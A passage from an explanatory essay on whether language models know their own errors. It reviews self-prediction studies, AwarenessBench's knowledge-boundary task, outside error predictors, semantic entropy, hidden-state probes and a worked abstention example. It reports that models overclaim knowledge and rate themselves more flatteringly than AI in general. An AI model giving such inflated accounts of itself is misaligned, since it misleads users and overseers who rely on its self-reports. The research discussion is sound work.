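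Accuracy by subject is the evaluation closest to factual self-knowledge, but it is a poor test of privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in it is specific to a model, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. A model therefore had very little private information to report. Still, models hardly predicted even the shared pattern from a general description, with a correlation of 0.06.

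These results don't contradict the evidence on single questions. When a model reads a question about LeBron James, the name immediately affects its hidden states. But its average accuracy in medicine depends on its answers across thousands of possible conversations, so the hidden states in any one conversation need not contain that information. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a similar explanation. A model might recognize that it doesn't know one drug's side effects but have only a generic idea of how good it is at pharmacology.

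The self-reports of newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were about as accurate as those of smaller models, although a small improvement is within the margin of error. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI in general, predicting less harmful behaviour and higher accuracy scores.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks about single questions instead. Its "knowledge boundary" task uses 453 expert-level questions. A model answers each one, then is asked in a separate conversation whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the raw agreement between the model's claims and its results, so it depends heavily on how accurate the model is and how cautious it is about claiming to know.

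The benchmark gives 20.2 as the score for random guessing, but a model that chose "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin would score about 50, however accurate its answers were, so beating 20.2 is not evidence of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues compare scores on the full benchmark with scores on a smaller set that they also gave to people. The self-awareness scores in this comparison appear to come only from the knowledge boundary task, because the smaller set has no other self-awareness task. On the full set of questions, these scores range from 24 to 66, and 13 of the 18 models score below 50.

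Overclaiming is the most likely explanation for the low scores, because these questions are very hard. High scores are also ambiguous, because they don't separate better judgement from caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66 with its reasoning mode off and 56 with it on, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.

Li and colleagues also report that even their weakest group of people beat the median model on self-awareness by about 50%. That comparison is weak evidence about knowledge boundaries, because people answered only 15 questions of this kind and Li and colleagues automatically gave them 100% on another self-awareness task, recognising their own writing.

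### Asking, training and reading hidden states

An honesty method only has to predict errors to be useful, so it doesn't need to rely on introspection. The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it knows the answer or how confident it is. This takes little compute and works with any commercial model, but models without special training often overstate what they know.

A separate model can predict a model's errors better than that model's own confidence does. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on eight models' past answers, each labeled right or wrong. On MMLU, its AUROC for predicting Llama 3 70B's errors was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. They also used both scores to decide which questions to answer. With at most 5% of answers allowed to be wrong, the trained predictor gave 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama's own confidence.

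The outside predictor also did better when trained on records of several models, with an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B's errors, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on that model's record. This suggests that many errors follow patterns common to different models. But the predictor worked less well on new sets of questions, where a developer would have to collect more graded answers or adjust its scores.

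Training a model to admit ignorance can improve its reports or just make it more cautious. It also changes the model that the reports are supposed to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved. Some of their self-descriptions then fitted the earlier version better than the new one. Developers should therefore retest the reports on the final model and after every later update.

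Methods that don't depend on self-reports avoid some of these problems. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

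Here p(c) is the share of probability in group c. If ten answers about an obscure person's birthplace name five cities twice each, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If nine answers about Obama's birthplace say Chicago and one says Honolulu, the entropy is only about 0.5 bits. The method would flag the first question but probably not the second, even though its most common answer is wrong. It detects arbitrary answers, so it misses errors a model makes consistently.

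In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) read hidden states instead. They used web searches to label invented names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained linear probes to detect them token by token. The probes can run while the model is writing, without sampling more answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, they reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although their training labels covered only entities.

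Labelled answers from one model could also train effective probes for another. This reduces the high cost of labelling, but it raises doubts about whether the probes detect a model's private record of having made something up. They may instead detect that a name in the text doesn't fit the model's factual knowledge, which they could also do with text from another model.

An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entities in a set of answers are invented, and the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 40 of the invented entities would also flag about 160 real ones, so four in five alarms would be false. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a web search, but not if it deletes the sentence.

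A detector that responds mainly to whether a name looks real may also miss errors in which a real entity is used incorrectly. For example, the paper that Claude wrongly credited to Karpathy exists, and so does Chicago.

### Why familiarity fixes only some errors

A worked example shows what a familiarity-based method can and can't do. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, half about famous people and half about people it barely encountered in training. If it answers every question, it gets 400 of the 500 about famous people right but only 50 of the 500 about the others, so 550 of its answers are wrong.

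Now suppose the model answers only when it recognises the name. It recognises 95% of the famous people and mistakenly recognises 10% of the strangers, and these rates are the same whether or not its answer would be right. The last row adds a second check, which estimates whether each answer is correct and keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| Rule for answering | Coverage | Right | Wrong, strangers | Wrong, famous | Error rate |
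|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 450 | 450 | 100 | 55% |
| Answer if the name is familiar | 52.5% | 385 | 45 | 95 | 27% |
| The same, with no strangers recognised by mistake | 47.5% | 380 | 0 | 95 | 20% |
| Perfect rejection of strangers, plus a correctness check | 34.2% | 304 | 0 | 38 | 11% |

Recognition removes 90% of the errors about strangers but only 5% of the errors about famous people. Even if the model rejected every question about strangers, a fifth of its remaining answers, all about famous people, would be wrong. The correctness check lowers the error rate to 11% but also rejects 76 right answers.

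An overall score would hide this weakness. Across all 1,000 questions, the familiarity rule in the second row lets through 86% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.7, which would look like good self-knowledge. But it lets through 95% of both right and wrong answers about famous people, and 10% of both about strangers, so its d′ within each group is 0. The rule identifies people the model knows little about, but within each group it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

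The benefit also depends on what users ask. If 900 of the 1,000 questions were about famous people, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, the error rate without any rule would be 27%. The familiarity rule would lower it only to 21%, and 171 of the remaining 180 errors would be about famous people. Developers who test a method mostly on obscure names could therefore greatly overestimate how much it will help their users. They would get a better estimate by also reporting results separately for questions about equally famous subjects.
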